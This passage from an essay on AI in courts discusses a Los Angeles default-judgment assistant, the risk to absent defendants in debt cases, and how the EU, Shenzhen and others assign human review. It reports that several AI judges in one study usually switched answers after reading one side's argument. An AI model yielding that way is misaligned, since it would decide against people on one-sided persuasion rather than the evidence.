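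The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Adding a student raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working without it avoided, an example of automation bias. The researchers also replaced defendants' names with ones that suggest a different race or sex, and found almost no effect on accuracy. They plan a year-long study with the court, whose experienced staff may use the assistant differently.

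### The defendant who never appears

AI judges could reasonably start with divorces where neither spouse is trying to persuade anybody, once somebody has checked that both want the divorce. Default judgments are also uncontested, but they are less suitable because a defendant who doesn't respond hasn't necessarily agreed to the claim.

Suppose the bakery's owner stopped paying a personal credit card after the oven burned out, and later moved house. The bank sells the debt, and the buyer sues her in Los Angeles four years and two months after her last payment. The time limit for suing is four years, so she has a complete defence, but the court papers go to her old address. She first hears of the case when her employer starts sending part of her wages to the debt buyer.

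She would certainly have wanted to persuade the judge if she had known there was one. Since she wasn't there, she needed somebody to find the date of her last payment in about 55 pages of documents and compare it with the date of the lawsuit, as her lawyer would have done. This takes no empathy and hardly any judgment, so a system that doesn't get bored is well suited to it.

But giving a language model the company's papers and asking it who should win would be a mistake. Several of Suttle and Lillis's AI judges usually changed their answer after reading one argument for the other side, and in a default case the model gets only one side's argument. Openness to persuasion is useful when both parties are present, but an absent defendant is better off with a reviewer who is hard to persuade. The Los Angeles assistant avoids much of this danger because its questions are narrow and their answers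 are in the file.

A right to human review on request won't protect a defendant who doesn't know there is anything to request. Huq worried that the wrong people would ask for a human, but in these cases hardly anyone asks, so the review has to happen without a request. Courts could let software return a company's defective requests for judgment without involving a judge, but require a person to approve every judgment against someone who hasn't appeared. A company whose request is wrongly returned can complain and usually file it again, while a defendant may not find out about a wrongly approved one until the money has gone.

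She also needs reasons afterwards, even though nobody was there to argue. If the judgment stated the date of her last payment and the page it came from, she could see that the court had got the time limit wrong and would know what to say when she asked it to reopen the case.

### Where each place draws the line

The four approaches put humans at different points in the process, and they don't protect the same thing.

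| | What AI does or would do | What a human keeps | What this mainly protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Assists judges, including by drafting | The final decision | Human responsibility, with a right to contestable reasons for some automated decisions |
| Bagchi's proposal | Handles consensual divorces and early-hearing requests, predicts some verdicts | Judgment in disputed cases | Judges' time for cases that need argument |
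| Shenzhen | Summarises, suggests questions, drafts reasons | The decision and all responsibility for it | Human responsibility |
| Los Angeles | Checks requirements and cites the evidence | The decision to grant or refuse judgment | Accuracy and reasons that somebody can check |

Human responsibility is the easiest of these to write into a rule, and probably the easiest to satisfy formally. A judge's signature shows who is responsible for the oven judgment, but not whether the judge read the delivery note or whether anything the bakery's lawyer said could have changed the result.

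No approach in the table gives the parties a clear right to answer an AI draft before the judge adopts it. Bagchi's predicted verdicts might come closest, although his aim was speed. He had in mind commercial claims for money, like the oven case. If both sides saw a prediction that the seller would win because the order form doesn't mention continuous use, the bakery's lawyer could spend the hearing on that point. But the judge might stick too closely to the prediction, as the magistrate judges did to the $75,000 figure. And if only the judge saw it, the lawyer wouldn't know what she had to rebut.
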